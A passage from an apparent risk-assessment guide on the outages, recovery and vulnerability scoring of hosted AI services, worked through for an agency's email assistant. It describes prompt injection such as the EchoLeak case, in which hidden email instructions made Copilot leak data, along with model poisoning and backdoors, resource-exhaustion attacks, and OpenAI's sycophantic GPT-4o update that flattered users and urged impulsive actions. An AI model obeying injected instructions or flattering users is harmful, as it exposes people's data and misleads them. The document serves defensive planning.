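An API is the connection through which other software, such as the agency's assistant, uses a model.

A small number of incidents lasted far longer than the median. ChatGPT's mean time to resolve an incident was 3.64 hours, nearly three times its median, and 6% to 8% of each provider's incidents lasted more than a day.

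The availability in the third column can't be calculated from the first two columns, even with means in place of medians. Chu and colleagues measured the time between incidents from the start of one to the start of the next, so the matching formula is *A* = 1 − *MTTR* ÷ *MTBF*. ChatGPT's mean of 4.01 days between incidents would then give an availability of about 96.2%, well below the 99.66% in the table. The table's figure is higher because many incidents don't stop the whole service, and because OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. This weighting reduced ChatGPT's outage in the study from 5,185 minutes to 2,744. A customer affected by every partial outage would have had an availability of about 99.4%.

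Providers can also record an outage as starting later than it did, which makes it look shorter. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints rose at about 17:30, but OpenAI's record begins at 17:56, when its staff started investigating. They took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the problem and another 10 minutes to release a fix.

The latest figures are from 2026. The table below uses the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), and OpenAI's September figures as reported in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The last column converts each percentage into hours.

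| Service | Period | Reported uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to 4 September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| ChatGPT | 90 days to 4 September | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Anthropic API | 90 days to 10 June | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Anthropic API | 90 days to 26 August | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
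| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |

These figures suggest that OpenAI's APIs have become more reliable since the earlier study and Anthropic's less reliable, although either company may have changed how it counts failures. An agency should use recent figures for its own provider, and for the API if its system uses the API.

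OpenAI warns that its availability figures are aggregates and that a customer's availability may vary with the subscription, model and features it uses. Anthropic logged at least one incident in progress on 10 of the 14 days from 12 to 25 August 2026, though many of the incidents affected only certain models or the login page. On 18 August, for example, Claude Opus 5 had problems for more than two hours.

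Wu (2026), in the single-author preprint *AIDA*, reports much worse reliability. Wu combined status pages with other reports and counted every disruption to developers lasting 1 to 24 hours from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 such disruptions, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Each total is a little over 5% of the period. Because a fault in one model counts for its full length, this doesn't mean the services were down 5% of the time. The true figure for a particular customer probably lies between Wu's and the status page's.

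Wu calculated that the average disruption lasted 2.8 hours at Anthropic and 5.1 hours at OpenAI. Chu and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier, with more frequent but shorter failures at Anthropic.

User reports also suggest that AI services are failing more often. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of data from Downdetector, a site where people report outages. Across four AI apps, days with more than ten times a service's usual number of reports rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and 39 of the 51 were for Claude. These counts are weaker evidence than a provider's own log, because a fast-growing service will get more reports even if it fails no more often.

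In the earlier study, incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. Most would have happened during office hours for an agency in California but overnight for one in Sydney, where that window runs from roughly 1:00 to 9:00.

### Errors that monitoring can miss

A provider can also measure reliability by counting failed requests instead of lost time. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of Alibaba's software for running models, reports results from one production cluster over about 80 days. On nearly all days in the later part of that period, fewer than one request in 10,000 failed. Of the failures, 40.9% occurred because the software couldn't reach a server, lost its connection or waited too long for a reply. Many of these requests would probably succeed if sent again.

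But the customer's software has to detect the failure first. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some hosting companies return the standard code for success along with an error message. A program that checks only the code could treat that message as the model's answer, and the agency's assistant might then email it to an applicant.

### When a supplier's failure stops the service

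Three outages in the autumn of 2025 began at companies that few users of AI services deal with directly. On 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia for about 15 hours and took down the AI search service Perplexity. On 29 October, a bad configuration change at Microsoft Azure disrupted many Microsoft services, including Copilot, for more than eight hours. On 18 November, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, and many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. The worst of the outage lasted about three hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a large attack, which shows how hard it can be to tell a fault from an attack during an outage.

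Such dependencies seem to be a major cause of disruption. Of the model providers' disruptions for which Wu found a stated cause, 27% came from an upstream cloud service, 20% from a deployment or configuration change and 19% from too little capacity. However, 95% of status reports gave no root cause, and the incidents that providers choose to explain may not be typical.

Chu and colleagues observed no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. In their data, however, ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days but on 24% of the days when Claude had one (7 of 29). This difference may mean little, because the sample is small and both services fail more on weekdays.

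ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents on 3 September 2026. Press coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Microsoft's official history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the failures were connected.

The closest case to the agency's assistant was in November 2026, when a fault in Microsoft 365 made Claude's mail, calendar and search tools return errors on many requests for about 24.6 hours, according to Anthropic. An agency whose assistant read email through those tools would have lost most of the assistant's service for a day, even while the model was available.

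### Worse answers without an outage

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the service kept answering requests.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too.

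The other two bugs began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second, a fault in the compiler software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the model drop its most probable next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic released a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished rolling it out on 18 September. Anthropic didn't mark its status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), as resolved until 17 September.

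The early stage would have been very hard for a customer to detect. If 0.8% of replies are affected, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 55% chance of seeing at least one affected reply. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 375 replies, by the rule of three, and the reviewer still has to recognise the reply as bad. The agency's best test is probably to put the same set of made-up emails through the assistant every day and compare the results.

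This is one provider's account of one episode, so it doesn't give a rate. Other providers may have had similar bugs without publishing anything.

### Hardware failures during training

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for a single job, and one failure can stop all of them. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 graphics chips, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

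The individual parts were fairly reliable. If failures are independent, a cluster's mean time between failures is one unit's mean time divided by the number of units. One interruption every 3.1 hours among 16,384 chips therefore means almost six years between interruptions for each chip, including those caused by its share of the other equipment.

Training can tolerate these interruptions because the software regularly saves its progress. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips. ByteDance's cluster was smaller and would have had fewer interruptions anyway, so better software may explain only part of the difference.

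These figures are little help in predicting whether the agency's assistant will work tomorrow. An interrupted training job delays a future model, but a service that answers requests can usually send them to another machine when one fails.

### Attacks on capacity and cost

An attacker can also cause an outage by using up the service's computing capacity. Overloading an ordinary website usually takes a flood of traffic. A generative model is easier to overload because some requests need far more computation than others, and the text the model reads can affect how much computation it does.

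In *OverThink*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on models that reason at length before answering. When they planted irrelevant puzzles in the material a model retrieved, the model answered up to 46 times more slowly on one set of questions and up to 18 times more slowly on another. Because the answers could still be correct, a user might notice only the delay.

Many customers pay by the token, so the same attack can also run up a bill. Suppose the agency's assistant normally spends 2 cents on an email, and someone sends it 5,000 emails in a day that each cost 46 times as much. That day's bill would be about $4,600. A spending limit of $100 a day would cap the loss, but the attack would reach it in about half an hour, and the assistant would then stop answering everyone. A limit for each sender works better, though an attacker can use many addresses.

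Attacks that use stolen passwords can cost victims more. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2024 that criminals who ran models through a victim's cloud account could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. None of these figures measures how often such attacks happen. An overload caused by an attack can look like one caused by heavy legitimate use, so some of the disruptions that providers attribute to a lack of capacity may be attacks.

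### Why outages are easier to estimate than attacks

A count of 303 disruptions at one provider is enough to estimate their rate to within about 11%, if the disruptions are independent and conditions stay the same. Neither assumption quite holds, since Chu and colleagues found that bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, and the Anthropic API's reported downtime fell by about a third between June and August 2026. Even so, an estimate of next year's downtime is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

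The agency has nothing comparable for attacks, because even a year without a detected campaign can't rule out a rate of three a year. A few years of records also contain too few very long outages to give a rate. Status pages can't show how likely a provider is to go out of business or withdraw the model the agency uses.

### Expected downtime for the email assistant

The table below shows how the agency can combine its components. The inputs are illustrative, but the one for the model is close to the Anthropic API's recent record.

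| Component | Availability | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Email service | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Case-file software | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| The agency's own application and network | 99.7% | 26.3 hours |
| **Whole assistant** | **98.9%** | **96.0 hours** |

The total assumes that the components fail independently. If they shared a cloud provider and their failures always coincided, the assistant would be down for only 43.8 hours a year, but staff would lose their email and case files at the same time and couldn't do the assistant's work by hand. One failure as long as Microsoft's in November would use up nearly three years of the email service's allowed downtime.

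These figures support the agency's earlier rating of an outage as Almost certain, but that rating covers both minor and serious outages. The agency would learn more by rating the likelihood of a longer outage, such as a full working day without the assistant.

If 500 emails arrive each day at a steady rate, 96 hours of downtime a year would delay about 2,000 replies, most of them by a few hours. If a silent fault like the one in 2025 happens every two years and affects 0.8% of replies for 30 days, it would produce 120 flawed replies each time, or an average of 60 a year. The agency would know which replies were late and could apologise for them, but it might never find most of the flawed ones, any of which could give an applicant the wrong deadline.

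## Recovery after an attack or a failure

The harm from an incident depends partly on how soon the agency notices it, how well the agency copes without the assistant, and how much of the damage is reversible. The agency can send a late reply as soon as the assistant works again, but it can't take back a reply that gave an applicant the wrong deadline.

Recovery has become slower for computer systems in general. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guide to handling security incidents. It reports that organisations usually recovered within a day or two when the previous edition came out in 2012, but now often need weeks or months.

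### From detection to the final review

If a stranger's email makes the assistant send out other people's case files, the agency has to detect the leak, contain it, switch to another way of working, restore the assistant, verify that it is safe to use, and learn from what happened. Some of these steps overlap.

Detection depends on good records. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends logging prompts, answers, retrieved documents and every use of a tool. The agency's log would show which files the assistant opened and where it sent them.

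Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, and the best method depends on how the system is built. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting a system's memory, quarantining a suspect source of documents, or disabling an agent's tools. For example, if an agency's AI assistant were leaking data in the messages it sent, the agency could stop the leak by turning off the sending tool, and the assistant could still draft replies.

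The agency should copy the evidence before containing the attack, because wiping the assistant's memory might delete the only record of the hidden instructions. It also needs to keep the assistant's original output, since a model may respond differently to the same input a second time. Nelson and colleagues point out that watching an attacker for longer can conflict with recovering quickly. If personal files are leaking, however, stopping the leak should usually come first.

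Falling back keeps the service going by other means, such as a second model or staff who answer by hand. Restoration then returns the assistant to use. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and fixing the root cause before a restored system goes live. After a prompt injection, the root cause may have no complete fix, so the agency may have to reduce the assistant's permissions instead.

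Verification is also harder than for ordinary software. An organisation that runs its own model can compare a digital fingerprint of the restored weights with one it recorded earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI released guidance on signing models, which helps to reveal tampering, together with its incident framework (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). But a matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are unchanged. The agency has to test a changed model to find out whether it behaves well. If a fault had affected 1% of replies, the agency would need about 300 test replies, all without the fault, to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

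The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Nelson and colleagues say that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they find them, which makes sense when recovery may take months.

### How quickly to recover, and to what point

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. A recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest they are prepared to be without a service after a disruption. A recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent data they are prepared to lose, measured in time. With an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one hour, the service should be back within four hours with no more than the last hour's data missing. An organisation that makes one backup a day can't meet that RPO, because it could lose almost 24 hours of data.

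These targets mean different things for different parts of the email assistant. Its conversation memory holds notes on earlier exchanges, and its document index is a searchable copy of the case files, usually stored as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

| Part | Recovery time | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Time to switch to an earlier version or another model | The version to return to, since ordinary use doesn't normally change the weights |
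| Conversation memory | Time to reload it, or to start with an empty one | How much recent memory the agency can lose |
| Document index | Time to reload or rebuild it | How far the index can lag behind the case files |
| Completed actions | Time to find and correct them | No earlier point to return to, because a sent email stays sent |

The agency can rebuild the index if the original files survive, but this may take too long. At 50 documents per second, indexing 3 million documents would take nearly 17 hours. An agency with a four-hour recovery time objective (RTO) would therefore need a backup of the index as well as the files. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends secure backups of models and embeddings.

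After tampering, the latest backup may be the wrong one to use. Suppose a malicious instruction sat in the assistant's memory for 20 days before anyone found it, and the agency keeps nightly backups for 14 days. Every backup would then contain the instruction, and the agency would have to start with an empty memory or pick out the bad entries by hand. To avoid this, it should keep some backups for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

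Restoring old data can also cause new mistakes. If the agency restores the assistant's memory from last night's backup, the assistant may have no record of the emails it answered this morning and may answer them again. A separate log of sent messages that the restoration doesn't overwrite can prevent this.

### What can and can't be undone

Some events end as soon as the system works again, while others leave harm that no technical repair can reach.

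| Event | What restores the service | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The failed component returns | A backlog of email |
| Bad update | The provider goes back to the earlier version | Bad replies already sent |
| Poisoned model | Retraining on clean data, or a different model | Uncertainty about whether the poison has gone |
| Leaked data | Closing the leak | Copies in other people's hands |
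| Message sent in error | Fixing whatever caused it | Anything the recipient did because of it |

Restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model works only if that version predates the poisoning. If the poisoned documents were in the main training data, every later version may have the same backdoor. The developer would then have to find the documents, perhaps only 250 of them, and retrain the model without them, which is very expensive for a leading model. Meanwhile, the agency would have to switch to another model.

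How much a response can help depends on what leaked. The agency can cancel a leaked password within minutes, which makes the copy useless, as Hugging Face could with the credentials exposed in its July breach. If an applicant's medical history or home address leaks, the agency has no way to cancel it, and a faster recovery helps only by limiting how many more files get out.

The agency can sometimes undo the effects of a message sent in error. If the assistant gave applicants the wrong deadline, the agency could write to them and agree to accept late applications, provided it knew which replies were wrong. Holding every reply in an outbox for an hour before sending it would also help. At a steady 500 emails a day, a fault that went unnoticed for 40 minutes would affect about 14 replies, and staff could still cancel them all.

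### OpenAI's rollback in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of recovery, though it concerns a bad update, which is among the easier problems to reverse. The update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

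The recovery went as follows:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update. It finished on Friday.
- By Sunday, the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm.
- On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

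OpenAI finished rolling back the ChatGPT update for free users first and for paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The episode lasted about five days. The rollback took one of them, so even an instant rollback would have shortened the episode by only about a fifth. Faster detection would have helped much more, because most of the time passed before OpenAI had recognised the problem. Changing the system prompt was useful containment because the company could do it before the slower repair was ready.

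OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to launch. It later concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. It said it would in future treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

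OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a customer who saw worse answers might not have known that the model had changed. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies that are buying a system to find out how the supplier handles model versions. If the contract lets an agency stay on a fixed version, the agency can test an update before the assistant starts using it.

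The rollback restored the model, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of the resulting harm.

### What a backup model is worth

If two services fail independently and the agency can always switch between them, it loses service only when both are down:

*A* = 1 − (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)

If the main model is available 99.5% of the time and a backup is available 99%, their combined availability is 1 − 0.005 × 0.01, or 99.995%. Expected downtime falls from 43.8 hours a year to about 26 minutes. This is a large benefit from a second contract, but the agency is unlikely to get all of it.

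Suppose both models run on the same cloud service, which is available 99.8% of the time, and their overall availabilities are still 99.5% and 99%. When the cloud fails, both models fail. If *S* is the cloud's availability, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the models' availabilities while the cloud is working, then

*A* = *S* × [1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)]

Here *a*₁ is 0.995 ÷ 0.998 and *a*₂ is 0.99 ÷ 0.998, which gives an availability of about 99.80%. The agency would expect 17.7 hours of downtime a year, almost all of it from the shared cloud.

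The switch can fail too. The backup's password may have expired, or its account may allow too few requests. If the switch works a share *s* of the time when the agency needs it, and the models are otherwise independent,

*A* = *A*₁ + (1 − *A*₁) × *s* × *A*₂

The same formula can account for a backup that works but gives worse answers. The agency probably wrote its instructions for the main model, and the backup may follow them differently. If the backup produces a usable reply to only 80% of emails, the agency gets 80% of the benefit.

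| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Independent backup, switch always works | 99.995% | 0.4 hours |
| Shared cloud, switch always works | 99.80% | 17.7 hours |
| Independent backup, switch works 90% of the time | 99.95% | 4.8 hours |
| Independent backup, switch works half the time | 99.75% | 22.1 hours |
| Independent backup, 80% of replies usable | 99.90% | Equivalent to 9.1 hours |

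Switching to a backup model takes time, even when the switch works reliably. If the main model's failures lasted 2.8 hours on average, as Wu found for disruptions at Anthropic, 43.8 hours of downtime a year would mean about 16 failures. Taking 15 minutes to notice each failure and switch would add up to about four hours of downtime a year, far more than the 26 minutes when both models are down. The backup could also be overloaded, because the failed provider's other customers may all switch to it at once.

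The model is also only one part of the assistant. A perfect backup model would cut the assistant's expected downtime from 96 hours a year to about 53, assuming the availabilities used earlier for the email service, the case-file software and the agency's own network. The agency would need to improve the other components to reduce downtime much further.

A backup model can make security worse. Suppose 2% of prompt injection campaigns succeed against the main model and 20% against the backup. If two campaigns a year arrive at random and the backup runs 0.5% of the time, the backup adds only about 0.002 expected successful attacks a year. But an attacker who could overload the main model or waited for a public outage would face the backup every time. The agency could guard against this by letting the backup draft replies but not send them.

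### What guidance and the law ask for

NIST's general guide applies to any type of system, so it is useful for the administrative side of recovery. In it, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to set criteria for starting recovery, restore essential services in the right order, check restored systems before use, and declare recovery complete when agreed criteria are met. They also recommend coordinating the incident response plan with the business continuity plan, which covers how the organisation keeps working during a disruption.

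Each recommendation has a priority for incident response. Testing and protecting backups is rated High, while assessing critical suppliers before buying from them is rated Low. For an agency that relies on a hosted model, the supplier's ability to restore the service matters at least as much as the agency's own backups, so it would be sensible to treat both as high priorities.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to remove poisoned data, rebuild embeddings, return to a secure version of the model, and bring services back in stages with closer monitoring. It says model providers should secure the model and the computers it runs on, while customers should filter what passes through their own applications and detect incidents. It also says contracts must define who does what during an incident.

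Its sample step-by-step playbooks are less complete. The one for prompt injection quarantines a user's session, filters retrieved documents or disables an agent, then alerts the security team and records the event. It has no step for turning the service back on or correcting messages the agent already sent. The playbook for a poisoned memory includes deleting or relabelling the bad entries, but not testing whether this worked. An agency that copied either playbook would have to add the missing steps.

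The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the security non-profit OWASP, is for security staff who know little about generative AI. It gives separate advice for attacks on an AI system, its supply chain and an outside model provider, and covers recovery from each. This is useful because the agency could restore its own index after an attack, but could do little except wait or switch providers if its provider were attacked. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) proposes extending an organisation's existing incident response to AI, and warns that AI malfunctions could threaten the survival of a business.

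Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, can provide this robustness. A backup is therefore one way to comply, but not a universal requirement, and the article sets no recovery time. It will also require, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning.

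Article 15 doesn't apply to these systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. If the example agency were in the EU, its assistant would probably not count as high-risk while it only answered letters, but it might if the agency used it to judge who qualifies for a benefit.

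### How recovery affects a risk score

The Australian tool does not rate recovery separately, but how quickly and easily a problem can be repaired helps determine its consequence level. For problems with access to services, the Digital Transformation Agency describes a Minor event as reversible and short-term. A Moderate one takes substantial effort and resources to resolve, a Major one needs outside technical help, and a Severe one is irreversible.

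The agency rated an outage of the email assistant as Minor and Almost certain, which gives a Medium rating. If staff had no practical way to take over and outages caused considerable delays, the consequence could be Moderate, and the rating would be High. Better recovery wouldn't bring the rating down to Low while outages remained Almost certain.

The Digital Transformation Agency asks officers to explain how new controls, such as a fallback, affected the residual rating. That explanation could include the results of a recovery test. The agency also suggests naming the person responsible for stopping the system in an emergency, and says agencies should be ready to disengage the system quickly and safely.

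CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, treats recovery differently. Version 4.0 rates the severity of a software weakness from 0 to 10 and has an optional Recovery metric. The options in CERT/CC's *Recovery*, a definition from an American software security centre, are:

- Automatic, if services recover by themselves after an attack
- User, if the user has to intervene
- Irrecoverable, if the user can't restore the services.

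Recovery is a supplemental metric, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains in *CVSS V4.0* that supplemental metrics don't alter the severity score. Two weaknesses could therefore have the same score even if a service recovers by itself from an attack on one and never recovers from an attack on the other. Sorting weaknesses by score alone won't show this difference.

The metric also covers only the performance and availability of services. An attack that leaked every case file without interrupting the assistant could count as Automatic, although nobody could undo the leak. The metric also fits hosted models poorly. A service that only the provider can restart is literally irrecoverable by the user, even if the provider restores it within an hour.

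Nelson and colleagues suggest a third use of recovery in ratings, as one factor in deciding which incident to deal with first. They give no scale for it, so an organisation would have to decide for itself whether an incident that is hard to recover from should get attention sooner, or whether staff could do more good elsewhere.

### Testing recovery

Developers publish attack success rates for generative AI systems, but there seems to be no comparable, widely used benchmark for recovery. Much of the public evidence comes from real incidents and outage records, which show how long providers took to repair their own services but not how long customers took to switch models, restore an index or correct bad replies. The figures from Meta and ByteDance cover only training jobs.

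The agency therefore needs to test its own recovery. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and technical drills that measure response times and check that recovery processes work. Staff may discover in a tabletop exercise that nobody knows who can turn off the assistant, but they need a drill to find out whether the backup model responds.

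A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the switch is reliable, though. If the agency tests it once a month and it works all 12 times, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with the same two independent models, the agency would expect about ten hours of downtime a year instead of 26 minutes. The switch may also fail more often in real outages than in planned drills, because outages can happen at night or when the backup is overloaded.

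The drills should cover correcting actions the system has already completed, which a backup model wouldn't speed up, as well as restoring lost service. For example, staff could pick a two-hour period, pretend that every reply in it gave the wrong deadline, and time how long they take to find the recipients and prepare corrections.

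## Severity scores for vulnerabilities in AI systems

Security teams usually give each weakness found in a system a severity score, which helps them decide what to fix first. The most widely used scoring method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and newer methods are meant to adapt severity scores to AI agents.

### What a CVSS base score measures

A base score in CVSS 4.0 comes from eleven questions about a vulnerability. Five concern the attack: whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. The other six concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in other systems. The answers give a score from 0 to 10, in four bands:

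- Low: 0.1–3.9
- Medium: 4.0–6.9
- High: 7.0–8.9
- Critical: 9.0–10.0.

The CVSS scale is based on experts' views about which combinations of answers are worse, not on records of attacks. None of the eleven questions covers how many people want to attack the system or how often they try, so a score of 9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of attack. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known flaws. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

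The base score also leaves out the circumstances of the organisation using the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, explains that the base score assumes the worst about current threats and the user's environment. An organisation can then adjust the score. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes the labels that show which adjustments a score includes: CVSS-B for the base alone, CVSS-BT with threat information, CVSS-BE with the environment, and CVSS-BTE with both.

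Most people see only the base score, because NVD doesn't assess the other parts of the score. If a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD scores it 10.0, the maximum, so a 10.0 can mean that outsiders know almost nothing about the flaw.

CVSS has no metric for attack success rate. An assessor could easily give a model the same score whether 2% or 20% of attack campaigns against it succeed, because the attacker needs the same access and can do the same damage in both cases.

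### EchoLeak: one flaw with several scores

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful test of CVSS because it resembles the attack that most worries the agency. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak private data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, customers didn't need to do anything, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

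The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists a score of 9.3 on CVSS 3.1, the previous version. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from a security company's vulnerability tracker, lists a score of 7.5.

Both scores are based on an attack that works over the internet, is simple, needs no account or user action, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality. The only difference is that the 9.3 also includes a small loss of integrity and a "changed" scope, which means that the attack affects something outside the vulnerable component's security boundary.

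The CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much each point matters. With an unchanged scope, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

*exploitability* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

*impact* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The four decimals in the first line are the values for an attack this easy. In the second line, *C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. If the scope is changed, the impact formula is slightly different and the total is multiplied by 1.08.

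| Scope | Loss of integrity | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 | High |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | High |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | High |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 | Critical |

The two disagreements change the band only in combination, and both are reasonable. Copilot works with its user's permissions, so one assessor might treat the user's mailbox as part of the same system and another as a separate system that Copilot exposed. The same question would arise for the agency's assistant and its case files. CVSS 4.0 replaces scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and other systems, but an assessor still has to decide where the boundary between them lies.

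A third score, 8.1 (High), is also defensible. Microsoft's record lists working attack code as unproven and an official fix as available. CVSS 3.1 multiplies the base score of 9.3 by 0.91 for the unproven code and by 0.95 for the fix, which gives 8.1. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists both scores for a different Copilot flaw with the same set of answers.

The two Copilot flaws also show that severity is a poor guide to likelihood. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Hive Pro (2023) recommends using alongside CVSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives EchoLeak an EPSS score of about 7.2% on 16 November 2026, higher than 94% of vulnerabilities. STAR Labs gives the other flaw a score of about 0.5%, though that figure may be from an earlier date.

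EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, and Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak on its own servers long before November 2026, so neither percentage is the chance that a particular customer will suffer a leak. EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE number. A weakness in how the agency connected its assistant to its case files probably wouldn't have one, so the agency couldn't look up the likelihood of its being exploited.

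### Microsoft's severity classes

Vendors also use their own severity labels, which don't have to follow CVSS. STAR Labs lists Microsoft's severity rating for the second Copilot flaw as Critical, but its exploitation rating as "Less Likely". Separate ratings let a customer see that Microsoft considers the harm serious without concluding that an attack is probable.

Microsoft has a separate classification for vulnerabilities in AI systems. It covers manipulation of a model's individual answers, manipulation of the model during training, and attacks that infer private information about the model or its data. It doesn't use a formula to rate severity. Prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, it is Important, one level lower. Microsoft handles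 merely offensive or wrong output separately, as a content problem.

A leak through the email assistant would be Critical by this standard, because the assistant sends routine replies without review. If staff had to approve every reply, the same leak would need a person's help and would probably be Important. Staff may approve a harmful reply without reading it properly, so the lower rating doesn't guarantee that a leak is much less likely. But two assessors are quite likely to agree on whether the attack needs a click, and probably less likely to agree on whether its scope is "changed".

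### How consistently people assign scores

Conflicting scores like EchoLeak's are not unusual. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had rated before. Most participants knew CVSS had problems but still considered it useful.

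The study covered ordinary software flaws. Scores for AI systems may well be less consistent, because assessors have had less practice rating these systems and the boundaries between model, application and data are less clear. An agency that compares scores from different suppliers should also look at the answers used to produce each score.

### The same threats under two methods

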